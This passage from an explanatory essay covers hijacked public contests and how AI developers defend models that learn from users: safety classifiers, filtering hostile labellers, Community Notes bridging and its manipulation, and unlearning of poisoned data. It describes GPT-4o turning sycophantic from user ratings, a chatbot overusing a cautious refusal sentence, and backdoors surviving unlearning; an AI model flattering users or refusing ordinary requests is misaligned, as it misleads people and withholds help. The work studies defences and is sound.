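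A word filter, which holds back any message containing a forbidden word, works instantly and costs almost nothing. The museum said that the crash had let through two comments with swear words. But HuffPost UK's *Starbucks PR Fail At Natural History Museum After #SpreadTheCheer Tweets Hijacked* quotes Kate Talbot, who photographed the screen, as saying that "well over half the tweets" were about tax or the treatment of staff. If both accounts are right, most of the hostile messages contained no swear words, and a working profanity filter would have let them through. Adding "tax" to the list would have stopped many of them, but a crude filter that matches parts of words would also have blocked any message containing "taxi".

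Starbucks promised to work with the wall's moderator so that "all content is consistently reviewed before published", according to HuffPost's *Starbucks' #SpreadTheCheer Hashtag Backfires As Twitter Users Attack Coffee Giant*. This is pre-moderation, in which someone checks each contribution before the host publishes it, counts it or trains a system on it. A human moderator can recognise a complaint about tax however politely it is worded, but must also decide whether a polite question about staff pay belongs on a wall meant for Christmas cheer. Few people would object to Starbucks keeping swear words off a screen at a family ice rink, but removing the question about pay would be harder to defend.

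### The vote for Batman

In 2013 the condom brand Durex asked Facebook users which city should get SOS Condoms, a rush delivery service ordered through a phone app. Batman, a conservative Muslim city in south-eastern Turkey, won with 1,577 votes, over 300 more than any other city, according to IBTimes UK's *Muslim Batman Wins SOS Durex Condom Contest*. Business Standard's *Batman voted 'No.1 city needing condom delivery'* (2013) reports that Durex then decided not to offer the service in Batman or anywhere else.

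A word filter would not have blocked votes for Batman, because it is a real city with an inoffensive name. A moderator might have approved them too, since any single vote could have come from someone who lived there. The Marketing Society's *Smart-thinking Durex SOS campaign hijacked* identifies the mistake as leaving the choice of city completely open. If Durex had listed ten cities where it could deliver, pranksters could still have picked the winner, but any of the ten would have been acceptable to Durex.

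The Harvard post on failed crowdsourcing recommends such limits and argues that they would also have protected NASA, whose check for offensive names did not stop "Colbert".

With a closed list, the host learns only which of its own ideas people like best. One reader of the Harvard post objected that boundaries can rule out brilliant ideas the organisers would never have had. This loss matters little for a delivery service, because the company knows better than the public where it has couriers. A closed list would have defeated the purpose of Frito-Lay's flavour contest, though. It would also turn a chatbot into a menu, when people use chatbots because they can type whatever they like.

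### Checking millions of messages

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 screened both users' messages and its own draft replies. Shuster and colleagues describe two checks, a list of keywords and a classifier trained on labelled examples to sort messages into safe and unsafe. If either check flagged a message, BlenderBot changed the subject. It also had prepared answers for a few topics, such as self-harm and covid. Epic later combined several safeguards in a similar way for its AI Darth Vader.

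Human moderators could not have done this job, because few users would wait for a moderator before each reply. Meta could have afforded the staff. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed conversations from the first 15 weeks, in which users sent about 2.46 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 6,800 hours, or about eight people working eight hours every day for those 15 weeks. Human checks are more practical for training data, which can be reviewed later.

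People also disagree about what is acceptable. When Meta paid workers to judge replies that BlenderBot's users had already rated, the workers agreed with 70 per cent of the likes and 79 per cent of the dislikes. To reduce such errors, Xu and colleagues had three workers judge each message in their sample and used the majority judgment, which tripled the work.

A classifier is fast enough for live conversation, but it may have been trained on the wrong examples. On four older collections of test messages, BlenderBot's classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much unsafe text it catches with how often the text it flags is unsafe. On conversations from the public website it scored 51. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifier had been blocking replies on that website, so the unsafe replies left in the data were ones it had missed. After Xu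 and colleagues retrained it on labelled conversations from the site, it scored 98 on that kind of data, though its score on one of the older tests fell from 86 to 79. A developer therefore needs examples of real misuse to build a good filter, so the filter is weakest when pranksters first reach a new chatbot.

Even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent people when bad entries are rare. Suppose a contest receives 10,000 entries and 100 of them are destructive, the one per cent that the agencies estimated for Gatzweiler and colleagues. A filter that catches 95 per cent of destructive entries and wrongly flags five per cent of the others will stop 95 destructive entries and 495 acceptable ones, so more than four in five of the entries it blocks are acceptable. A moderator who read only the 590 flagged entries could restore most of them with about six per cent of the work of reading everything,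 but the five destructive entries that the filter missed would still get through.

Training a chatbot to be cautious can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot to answer unsafe messages with a standard sentence suggesting another topic. It became almost perfectly safe even in the most hostile conversations, but it overused the sentence, and the share of its replies that an automatic grader rated good fell from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. They fixed this by varying the sentence and also training the model on harmless conversations in which it should not change the subject. The share rated good returned to 90 per cent, and the model stayed just as safe.

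### Judging users by their record

A single wrong rating may be a mistake, but a user who gets eight out of ten wrong is probably careless or hostile. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used this idea to protect chatbots that learn from the public. Their SafetyMix test simulates users who send messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from the labels, and the researchers measure how often it misjudges new messages, compared with the 50 per cent error rate expected from guessing.

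The defence first looks for suspect labels. It splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses the model to predict the labels in the remaining part. If the prediction differs from the user's label, the label is suspect. The simplest version discards only the suspect labels. A stricter version discards everything from users with too many suspect labels. A third version discards everything from the worst users and only the suspect labels from the rest.

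The table shows the classifier's error rate in three situations. In the second, half the users are hostile and reverse 80 per cent of their labels. In the third, half the users send only subtle abuse, without obvious swear words, and always mark it safe.

| Defence | All users honest | Half reverse most labels | Half send subtle abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
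| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of hostile data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Checking users' records as well as individual labels clearly helped against ordinary hostility. Removing suspect users was less effective on its own, because even hostile users labelled some messages correctly and the classifier lost those correct labels too.

All three defences were worse than none against subtle abuse. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was a lack of correctly labelled examples of such abuse. The model that checks the labels learns from the same data, so it may learn to classify subtle abuse as safe and fail to flag the hostile users' labels. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the version that removed both users and labels still found 63 per cent of the hostile material. The failure matters because a group willing to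 take its time corrupting a chatbot would have good reason to avoid obvious abuse.

These simulations are small, with each classifier learning from only 200 messages, about ten per user, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial chatbot would perform. The comparison between defences is more useful than the exact error rates.

The defence also harms honest users, because it treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. In the second situation, only 54 per cent of the material removed by the most effective version was hostile. A safety classifier can learn the most from people who recognise an insult that most others miss, but their labels could look just like those of careless labellers.

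### What real users did

Meta could test this on real people through BlenderBot's public website. Using an automatic classifier, Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of users were hostile or trying to trick the chatbot. They counted a conversation as hostile if the classifier flagged more than five per cent of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. Shuster and colleagues had already found that a user who sent one unsafe message was more likely than others to send another, so a user's record is useful information.

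Rude users may still rate replies honestly. In hostile conversations, paid workers judged 81 per cent of the replies users had liked to be good, compared with 77 per cent of unrated replies. The gap was larger in ordinary conversations, where the figures were 92 and 85 per cent. The hostile users' ratings were therefore less informative, but much of their feedback still seemed genuine. A developer who banned everyone who swore at a chatbot would lose some honest ratings.

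Xu and colleagues then used the public's ratings to train a model to recognise good replies. The model was right 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing ratings from suspect users raised this only to 82.0 per cent, a much smaller gain than the simulations had suggested. A model trained on paid workers' ratings reached 88.8 per cent with about a quarter as many examples, and combining the two sources gave 89.2 per cent. The comparison favours the paid workers somewhat, because other paid workers had decided the correct answers in the test. Still, for this chatbot, paying people to rate carefully improved accuracy far more than removing suspicious users did. It also gave a small paid group more influence on the chatbot than the people who used it.

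### Users who always lie

Ju's defence assumes that most people are honest, or at least that honest people agree with each other more than hostile ones do. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, asked what would happen if a coordinated group outnumbered the honest people.

He had several simulated users label each message and then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups in patterns of answers. It sorts the messages into two groups according to which users marked them safe or unsafe, without using their text, and estimates how each user tends to label each group. It then treats the larger group as safe, since a decent chatbot should produce more safe messages than unsafe ones.

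A user who is wrong 95 per cent of the time is nearly as useful to this method as one who is right 95 per cent of the time, because the developer can reverse the answers. In the simulations, the method worked well even when 90 per cent of the users were hostile, provided they lied consistently. In a majority vote, their false labels would have won. When the hostile users labelled messages at random, there was no pattern to reverse, and the method sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

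Ilagan did not test his method directly against Ju's, and he used only simulated users. The method excludes nobody, but it would be awkward to use in practice. Each message needed five raters, and each user had to label about 20 messages, five times as many as Ju's method would have required. Users would also lose privacy, because strangers would have to read messages from their conversations with a chatbot.

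### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach, called bridging, counts a contribution as good only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X publishes the ones that pass this test. Meta has adopted the same basic algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

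Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the core of the system. Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm tries to predict it:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous or strict a particular rater is than average. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. In practice each is a single number that usually corresponds to political leaning. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and the algorithm predicts that the rater will like the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X typically publishes a note if i_n is above 0.40.

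Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is zero), and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. Notes A and B each get 100 ratings. Note A is rated by 90 raters from the first camp, who all call it helpful, and ten from the second, who all call it unhelpful. Note B is rated by 50 raters from each camp, and 40 in each camp call it helpful.

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second:

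0.17 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n = 1

0.17 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.33 for note A, and f_n is −1, a strong slant towards the first camp. For note B, the average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so f_n is zero and i_n is 0.8 − 0.17, or 0.63. X would publish B, which has 80 per cent approval, and hold back A, even though A has 90 per cent. The real algorithm also penalises large values, which in this example lowers the scores to about 0.32 for A and 0.55 for B without changing the result.

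A group can win an ordinary vote by bringing more people, but another 900 people from the first camp would hardly help note A, because the formula would attribute their support to their viewpoint.

### Whether coordinated raters can defeat bridging

A group could still succeed if its members appeared to come from different camps. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, tested this in simulations based on real ratings. Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7 per cent could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings, or seven per cent under a more cautious assumption about how well the group could disguise its views. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could have done so. The researchers estimated the cost at about 30 dollars per note, nearly all of it for maintaining the accounts. They also found that a "not helpful" rating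 sometimes raises a note's score under the formula.

The simulations covered only the core formula, and the researchers did not manipulate any live notes. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and it requires several helpful ratings from each side. A public note also attracts new raters, who may vote it down. Getting a false note past the whole system and keeping it public therefore probably costs more than 30 dollars.

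Before publishing the study, X added a defence in which it asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and compares their verdict with the verdict from all ratings. If the two differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. Anyone can still rate any note, but a group can't be sure that its members will be in the sample. If X sampled one per cent of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts. The cost would rise to roughly 3,000 dollars, which would deter a prankster but probably not a government.

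Selvam and colleagues considered other defences that would have reduced openness more. Stricter identity checks would exclude some legitimate contributors, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. X could also stop publishing its code and ratings, which would make manipulation harder to plan, but outside researchers need both to find such weaknesses.

Raters can also work together to block helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 20 per cent of raters coordinated against helpful notes with a particular slant, the algorithm published none of those notes and treated the others normally. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their politics, a coordinated group of as few as five per cent of raters could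 be enough to block nearly all the targeted notes.

X's algorithm also checks raters' records, similar in spirit to Ju's defence. It ignores raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match its decisions. In the simulations, this check removed hostile raters while they were rare. But once about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down any note they thought helpful, they changed the algorithm's decisions, even without coordinating. Their records then improved because more of their ratings matched those decisions.

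Five per cent of all raters would be a large group on a platform where more than a million people have rated notes. The simulated raters were also spread evenly over the notes, whereas a real group could concentrate on a few. The study is therefore better evidence that the check on raters can fail suddenly than of how many people it would take to make it fail on X.

Even with honest raters, the algorithm held back more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes in most of Truong's simulations. It held back only 1.3 per cent in a smaller test where every rater rated every note, so a shortage of ratings seems to cause much of the problem. X itself had published only 8.3 per cent of all notes by January 2025. Publication took 26 hours on average, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

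X has tried to address both problems. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds, but since late 2025 has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is as strong as the evidence that was enough to publish earlier ones. It also points out that nobody has formally established what guarantees bridging provides, so researchers have to find the method's weaknesses by experiment.

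Bridging suits disputes between political camps, but many marketing hijacks didn't divide people along political lines. People across the political spectrum could enjoy Boaty McBoatface or a dishwashing liquid that tasted of chicken, so a bridging algorithm might well have approved both. It wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o from becoming sycophantic either, if users on all sides liked flattery. Like Ilagan's method, bridging also needs several people to rate the same item, so a developer can't apply it to a thumbs-up in a private conversation without showing that conversation to other people.

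### Inviting a sample

A host can avoid much of the trouble by choosing who contributes. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the participants as roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. They could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source website for large group discussions.

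Anthropic trains its models using a constitution, a written list of principles for how they should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the public's preferred rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and they found no loss in its performance on other tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and influence a model's behaviour. Written principles are also easier to inspect than ratings. A developer would notice a rule that said "flatter the user", but a thousand thumbs-up ratings might teach a model to flatter people without anyone noticing.

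For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI made changes where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80 per cent, reports that participants came from more than 50 countries, and mentions changes to the guidance on political content. Because the survey directly changed only the Model Spec, its effect on OpenAI's models depends on how closely they follow that document.

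Both projects let people contribute text or opinions without much risk of a hijack, because a group can't just decide to join. If a company drew 1,000 people at random from the roughly 260 million American adults, the chance of picking even one of the 401 people who won the naming contest would be about one in 650. Real surveys often recruit from people who have signed up to take them, so a determined group might improve its chances, but it would still have trouble getting enough members selected to change the result.

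This fits what contest agencies told Gatzweiler and colleagues, who heard that members of the agencies' curated communities misbehave less than participants in open contests. The agencies gave no separate figures, and those that offer such communities have a reason to speak well of them. A curated community also differs from a random sample. Its members have usually chosen to join and may want the agency to invite them again, so their good behaviour could come from selection or from that wish.

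An invited sample leaves out almost everyone. A group that makes up one per cent of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, too few for a company to learn much about what its members need from a chatbot. Anthropic's exercise included only Americans, though people in many countries use its models. OpenAI's was international, but the company wrote the document participants judged and decided what to change afterwards.

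Inviting a sample also means losing the publicity that made contests attractive to marketers. Frito-Lay wanted millions of people to talk about potato chips, and even a well-run survey of 1,000 would not have done that. The loss is more serious when the public has something to say that the host would rather not hear. If the New York police had privately surveyed a balanced sample of residents instead of launching #myNYPD, they would have avoided the embarrassment, but people with photographs of police violence would have had nowhere in the campaign to show them.

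## Overruling, removing and undoing

Screening and selection make a hijack less likely. If one happens anyway, the host can overrule the crowd, leave the unwelcome material up, or take it down. Removal is harder for a company whose model has learned from the crowd, because there may be no single item to take down.

### The ship that wasn't called Boaty

In March 2016 Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science, asked the public to suggest names for a £200 million polar research ship. The press release, the UK government's *The race is on* (2016), gave Shackleton and Endeavour as examples and asked for something inspirational. Its last line was "The final name will be selected by NERC." The release did not mention a vote, although visitors to the campaign's website could vote for names.

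NERC checked suggestions before publishing them and cut the list from 32,000 to 7,000, mostly by removing duplicates and names in poor taste. "Boaty McBoatface", suggested by James Hand, passed these checks and topped the poll with over 124,000 votes. On 6 May the science minister, Jo Johnson, announced that the ship would be named the *Sir David Attenborough*, after the broadcaster, whose name had just over 11,000 votes. One of the ship's remotely operated submersibles would be called Boaty McBoatface.

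The government was open about its decision. Its announcement, *UK's £200 million polar research ship named in honour of Sir David* (2016), gave both vote totals and explained that it had chosen Attenborough for his career as a broadcaster and natural scientist. It also stated that the government had made the decision, which the first press release had reserved for NERC. Ministers disagreed about the decision. According to City AM's *"We'd do it all again" say Boaty McBoatface competition creators*, the digital minister, Ed Vaizey, thought the government should respect "the will of the people".

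There is little evidence of how the public felt about the decision to reject the name. Matthews (2016), in *Boaty McBoatface rejected as Nerc faces questions from MPs*, found social media users calling it an affront to democracy, not all of them seriously. A parliamentary committee asked on Twitter whether the poll had been a triumph or a disaster, and 71 per cent of respondents chose triumph. However, only 109 people answered, and the question was about publicity rather than fairness.

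NERC had better figures for how much attention the campaign drew. Its head of communications told the committee that it had hoped to reach two million Twitter users but reached about 23 million with its own hashtag and 214 million with Boaty's. About 60,000 people watched at least a minute of its videos about the ship, compared with a few thousand for a normal NERC video. The MPs later concluded that the episode had increased public engagement with science, according to WiredGov's *MPs call for fairer science reporting and policy making* (2017). Neither the figures nor the MPs' conclusion shows whether voters minded being overruled.

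At the hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the MP Stella Creasy objected that people had believed they were voting for a name and then didn't get it. James Wilsdon, an academic who had voted for Boaty himself, replied that it was "always left slightly open" that someone would make a final decision. Both had a point, because NERC had reserved the decision from the first day, but in the notes at the end of a press release, which few voters would have read. When NERC later reminded people of this, Jonty Pearce, a columnist for *Yachting Monthly*, called it backtracking. Hand, at least, knew that NERC had the final say, as he wrote in a 17 April tweet reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Boaty McBoatface wins public poll for name for new £200m polar research*.

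### The name Kraft chose for itself

Kraft picked the name "iSnack 2.0" itself in 2009, so it had no vote to overrule, but it still had to drop the name. *Vegemite spin-off gets a name* (Drake, 2009) quotes Kraft's spokesman, Simon Talbot, praising the name's "personal call to action" and its relevance to snacking. Four days after the announcement, Kraft said it would try again, according to the NZ Herald. Talbot admitted that the name, particularly its technical side, had not resonated with people (*Vegemite dumps new brand name*, RNZ, 2009).

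For the second attempt, Kraft chose six names from the original entries and let the public vote for one of them or for "none of these". A market research firm ran the vote online and offline. "Cheesybite" won with 36 per cent of 30,357 votes, ahead of "Smooth" with 23 per cent, according to Marketing Mag's *iSnack 2.0 becomes Cheesybite*. Kraft had in effect used its veto before the vote, so it could accept any of the six names. If most people had chosen "none of these", Kraft would have found out before printing the labels.

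The British government rejected the name that 124,000 people had voted for and kept its own choice, while Kraft dropped its chosen name within days even though it had overruled no vote. The names they chose probably explain much of the difference. Members of the public had suggested Attenborough and thousands had voted for him, and Wilsdon thought it would be very hard for anyone to object. Kraft had no vote to show that anyone else liked "iSnack 2.0".

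### Chevrolet leaves the attacks up

In March 2006 Chevrolet invited people to make online adverts for the Tahoe, a large SUV. It supplied video clips and music, and contributors arranged them and added captions. Rose (2006) reports in *Commercial Break* that the contest drew more than 30,000 entries in four weeks. Most praised the car, but some used Chevrolet's footage to attack it. One, "Enjoy the Longer Summers!", blamed the Tahoe for melting the polar ice caps.

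The critical adverts stayed on the site, and many people assumed that nobody at Chevrolet had noticed them. Ed Peper, the company's general manager, responded in a blog post that Holtz quotes in *Chevy Tahoe kerfuffle*. He wrote that Chevrolet had decided early on not to remove adverts for their viewpoint, because bloggers would have "summarily destroyed" the company for doing so. Chevrolet did filter out vulgar entries.

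Outsiders have only the company's word that it planned this. One critic, B. L. Ochman, commented under Holtz's post that defending the campaign afterwards didn't show that Chevrolet had been aware of the problem. Chevrolet may also have made an exception by removing one satirical advert. The link to it stopped working soon after Consumerist's *Consumer-Made Ad Mocks Chevy* (2006) drew attention to it, though it isn't clear why. A copy soon appeared on YouTube.

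Peper called the contest one of Chevrolet's most creative and successful promotions. According to Rose, the site had 629,000 visitors, who stayed for more than nine minutes on average. Nearly two-thirds went on to Chevrolet's main website, and for three weeks the contest sent more people there than Google or Yahoo did. Tahoes also sold faster, taking 46 days on average in April, compared with almost four months a year earlier.

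The sales figures are weak evidence that the contest worked, because Chevrolet had also launched a redesigned Tahoe in January and paid for an entire episode of *The Apprentice* to promote it. The visitor figures are more convincing, but they can't show what would have happened if the company had deleted the attacks. Some visitors presumably came to see the attacks.

Tolerating criticism also had a downside. Critical adverts were a minority of the entries on Chevrolet's site, but according to Adweek's *World On A String*, they made up almost all of the roughly three dozen Tahoe adverts that people posted on YouTube. Deleting the originals would not have removed those copies, though, and would have given critics a second complaint.

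Chevrolet could tolerate attack adverts partly because it chose the winner itself. Critics could reach an audience, but they could not vote an attack advert into first place the way Pril's contributors did with the chicken design. A chatbot operator can tolerate less, because its chatbot's replies seem to come from the company itself.

### Kiwibank takes the pictures down

The case of Kiwibank, a state-owned bank in New Zealand, shows what can happen when a company tries to remove jokes that are already circulating. It was not a hijack, because the bank had not invited anyone to contribute. Kiwibank's mascot is Buck, a cartoon sheep with green wool. In July 2026, people on X began joking that they found her attractive, and some artists drew sexually explicit pictures of her.

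Donnell (2026), in *Kiwibank is desperately trying to stop people...*, reports that interest was already fading by 16 September, when the bank began sending legal notices under an American copyright law. X removed the pictures and replaced them with a message that the copyright owner had reported them. Users responded by posting dozens more, and the best-known of the original posts has now had more than four million views, according to eNCA's *NZ bank in free speech row over 'explicit' sheep memes* (2026).

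The bank's spokesman, Ben Mabon, said the bank was responding to "explicit and harmful content being shared using Buck's image" and that doing nothing would have been wrong. But some of the notices went to people who had only posted a picture from the bank's own adverts with a joke. One artist replaced a removed drawing with one of a different sheep with black wool, which was also removed. New Zealand's Free Speech Union accused the bank of using copyright to censor speech it disliked.

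On 12 October Kiwibank released a video in which Buck compared her experience to deepfake sexual abuse, in which people make fake explicit images of a real person. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer who studies online abuse, told Donnell that a fictional sheep can't suffer those harms and that the comparison could undercut real victims. By then the American television host John Oliver had covered the story.

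The timing supports the view that the notices revived the joke. They may still have reduced the number of explicit pictures online, which was Kiwibank's stated aim, but the bank has published no figures.

Kiwibank was also removing posts from other people's accounts, whereas Walkers had deleted videos from its own account. Contributors are less likely to protest if the host removes material before anyone sees it. NERC held back about 25,000 suggestions and Chevrolet filtered out vulgar adverts, and neither decision became the main story.

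### Announcing a veto

The ship vote suggests that a host can overrule a crowd without much damage if it announces beforehand that it may do so and then does it openly. Henkel did neither when it changed its rules during the Pril vote.

The rules of Malibu's video contest limited the weight of the public vote in advance, but many entrants misunderstood them. An announcement seems to protect a host very little if contributors don't notice or understand it. NERC came close to the same mistake by reserving the final decision in the notes to a press release. Stating this beside the voting button would have been safer.

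Kraft's experience shows that a host can be fully entitled to choose and still choose something that people won't accept.

The announced veto may not be the main reason the ship vote ended well, either. The government also gave the winning name to a submersible and named the ship after a very popular man, and Wilsdon described the question as low-stakes. NASA offered a similar consolation when it gave Stephen Colbert's name to a treadmill. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the announcement from that of the consolation prize. Announcing a veto does at least answer the charge that the host changed the rules after losing.

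AI developers can also reserve a veto, as OpenAI did over new releases after the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI had never promised that users' ratings would decide which models it released, so it can ignore them without breaking a promise.

NERC could name its ship after the candidate it preferred, but a leaderboard operator can't move its own favourite to the top without making the ranking worthless, because a ranking is supposed to show what voters think. The operator can only discard votes under published rules that it would apply whichever model benefited.

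### Taking something back out of a model

A veto does little once a model has learned from the contributions. Epic could patch Darth Vader's filters within hours and Microsoft could switch Tay off, but OpenAI had to replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. A rollback like this also discards anything useful the model has learned since the earlier version. It requires a version from before the harmful contributions arrived, which may not exist if they were in the pre-training data.

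The developer can instead retrain the model without the harmful material, which is thorough but can take months for a large model. A third option is unlearning, which means adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes two standards. In exact unlearning, the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data, but this takes too much computation for large language models. Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. Because training involves chance, the usual definition compares probabilities. For any set S of possible models,

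P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11 per cent likelier for one model than for the other.

A developer can't directly check whether a model has unlearned something without retraining it, which is what the developer was trying to avoid. Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions instead. But a model that has only stopped giving the information can look the same as one that no longer contains it.

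### How much comes back

Some injected knowledge seems easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares how two image-and-text models unlearn real faces and landmarks, which they learned in pre-training, and invented ones, which the researchers added by fine-tuning. Performance on the invented ones fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. This is probably because an invented fact has few connections to anything else the model has learned, so the developer can more or less reverse the fine-tuning.

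This is encouraging for a company that finds false facts in a recent batch of ratings or chats, which also reach a model after pre-training, but less so for one whose model picked up a false claim from web pages during pre-training. The test may also make the methods look better than they are. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that injecting knowledge before removing it guarantees that the model has seen it, but also changes what the model already knew.

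A model can also regain knowledge that it seemed to have lost. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied several unlearning methods to four models, then briefly trained the models again to see what knowledge returned. Models regained the most after the methods that had looked best before this retraining. On Zephyr-7B-beta, the model that Hillel and colleagues poisoned with ratings, two methods had reduced accuracy on the unwanted knowledge almost to the level of guessing. After retraining, accuracy rose by 28 and 27 percentage points.

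The model treated with a third method regained 17 points for a different reason. The method had damaged the whole model, leaving it only 26 per cent accurate on general questions. Further training raised that to 55 per cent, so the 17-point gain partly reflected a recovery of general ability rather than of the particular knowledge. A developer that tested only for the unwanted knowledge would have missed the damage and judged the removal successful.

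Smaller damage is easier to miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticises standard tests because they check whether a model has kept knowledge far from the deleted subject, but not knowledge close to it. So a company that removed false claims about one medicine could damage the model's answers about similar medicines and still see a good overall score.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover deleted material even when a developer fine-tunes them on separate, harmless data. This especially concerns companies that update their models often, since each update could bring back the old behaviour. A company would have to repeat its tests after every update, not just after the repair.

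Poisoning is even harder to undo, because it is usually meant to change what a model does rather than to teach it a fact. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", summarises experiments in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods an unusual advantage by identifying exactly which examples were poisoned. The methods still often failed to remove the effect, across several kinds of attack and model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), apparently describing the same experiments, adds that backdoors remained after unlearning but were absent from a model retrained on clean data.

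So far, retraining is the more dependable remedy for a backdoor, and unlearning is more promising for isolated facts that a model learned recently. Even a successful repair changes only the model's weights. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on systems that also use retrieval, memory and other agents. They found too little evidence to show that unlearning removes an influence from all of these components. For example, if a chatbot has written a false claim into its notes on a user, correcting the model won't remove the claim from those notes.

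### Records that make a repair possible

Every definition of unlearning assumes that the developer knows what to remove. In a real hijack, the developer may know only that the model has started behaving strangely. The programmer whose chatbot began making racist remarks could trace them to one user because he had kept logs. A company with millions of users needs much more detailed records, and which records it needs depends on the remedy.

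| Remedy | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|
| Block a page or source | The address of each page used in an answer, and a copy of the text as it was then |
| Roll back | Earlier versions of the model, with dates and test results |
| Retrain | The training data, with a record of who sent each contribution and when |
| Unlearn | The same records, plus good examples to check that the model has kept related knowledge |

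Dated versions also help testers find the cause of a fault. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would have about 33 after a week. If the fault persists in every version after it first appears, testers can start with the middle version and keep halving the range to find the first faulty one in at most six rounds. They can then look at the contributions that went into it.

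The company still has to find out which of those contributions affected the model. Clarke and colleagues found that training a model on the suspicious batch alone can miss the poisoning. A better test is to repeat the whole update without the batch and compare the results. This takes more computation and is possible only if the company has kept everything else that went into the update.

Mistakes in tracing make the repair less effective. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests a method that uses a classifier to attribute a model's output to its training data. Unlearning worked less well when the classifier was less accurate, but the method still scored 0.82 out of 1 overall with a classifier that was right 88 per cent of the time. A coordinated group might be harder to trace, because its ratings can look just like those of honest users who happen to agree.

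Keeping such records conflicts with privacy. People who rate a chatbot's answer may not want the company to be able to trace the rating to them years later. A company can replace names with random codes, which still lets it find everything one account has sent. Removing the codes too protects users better, but then a company that finds one hostile rating can't look up the others from the same account.
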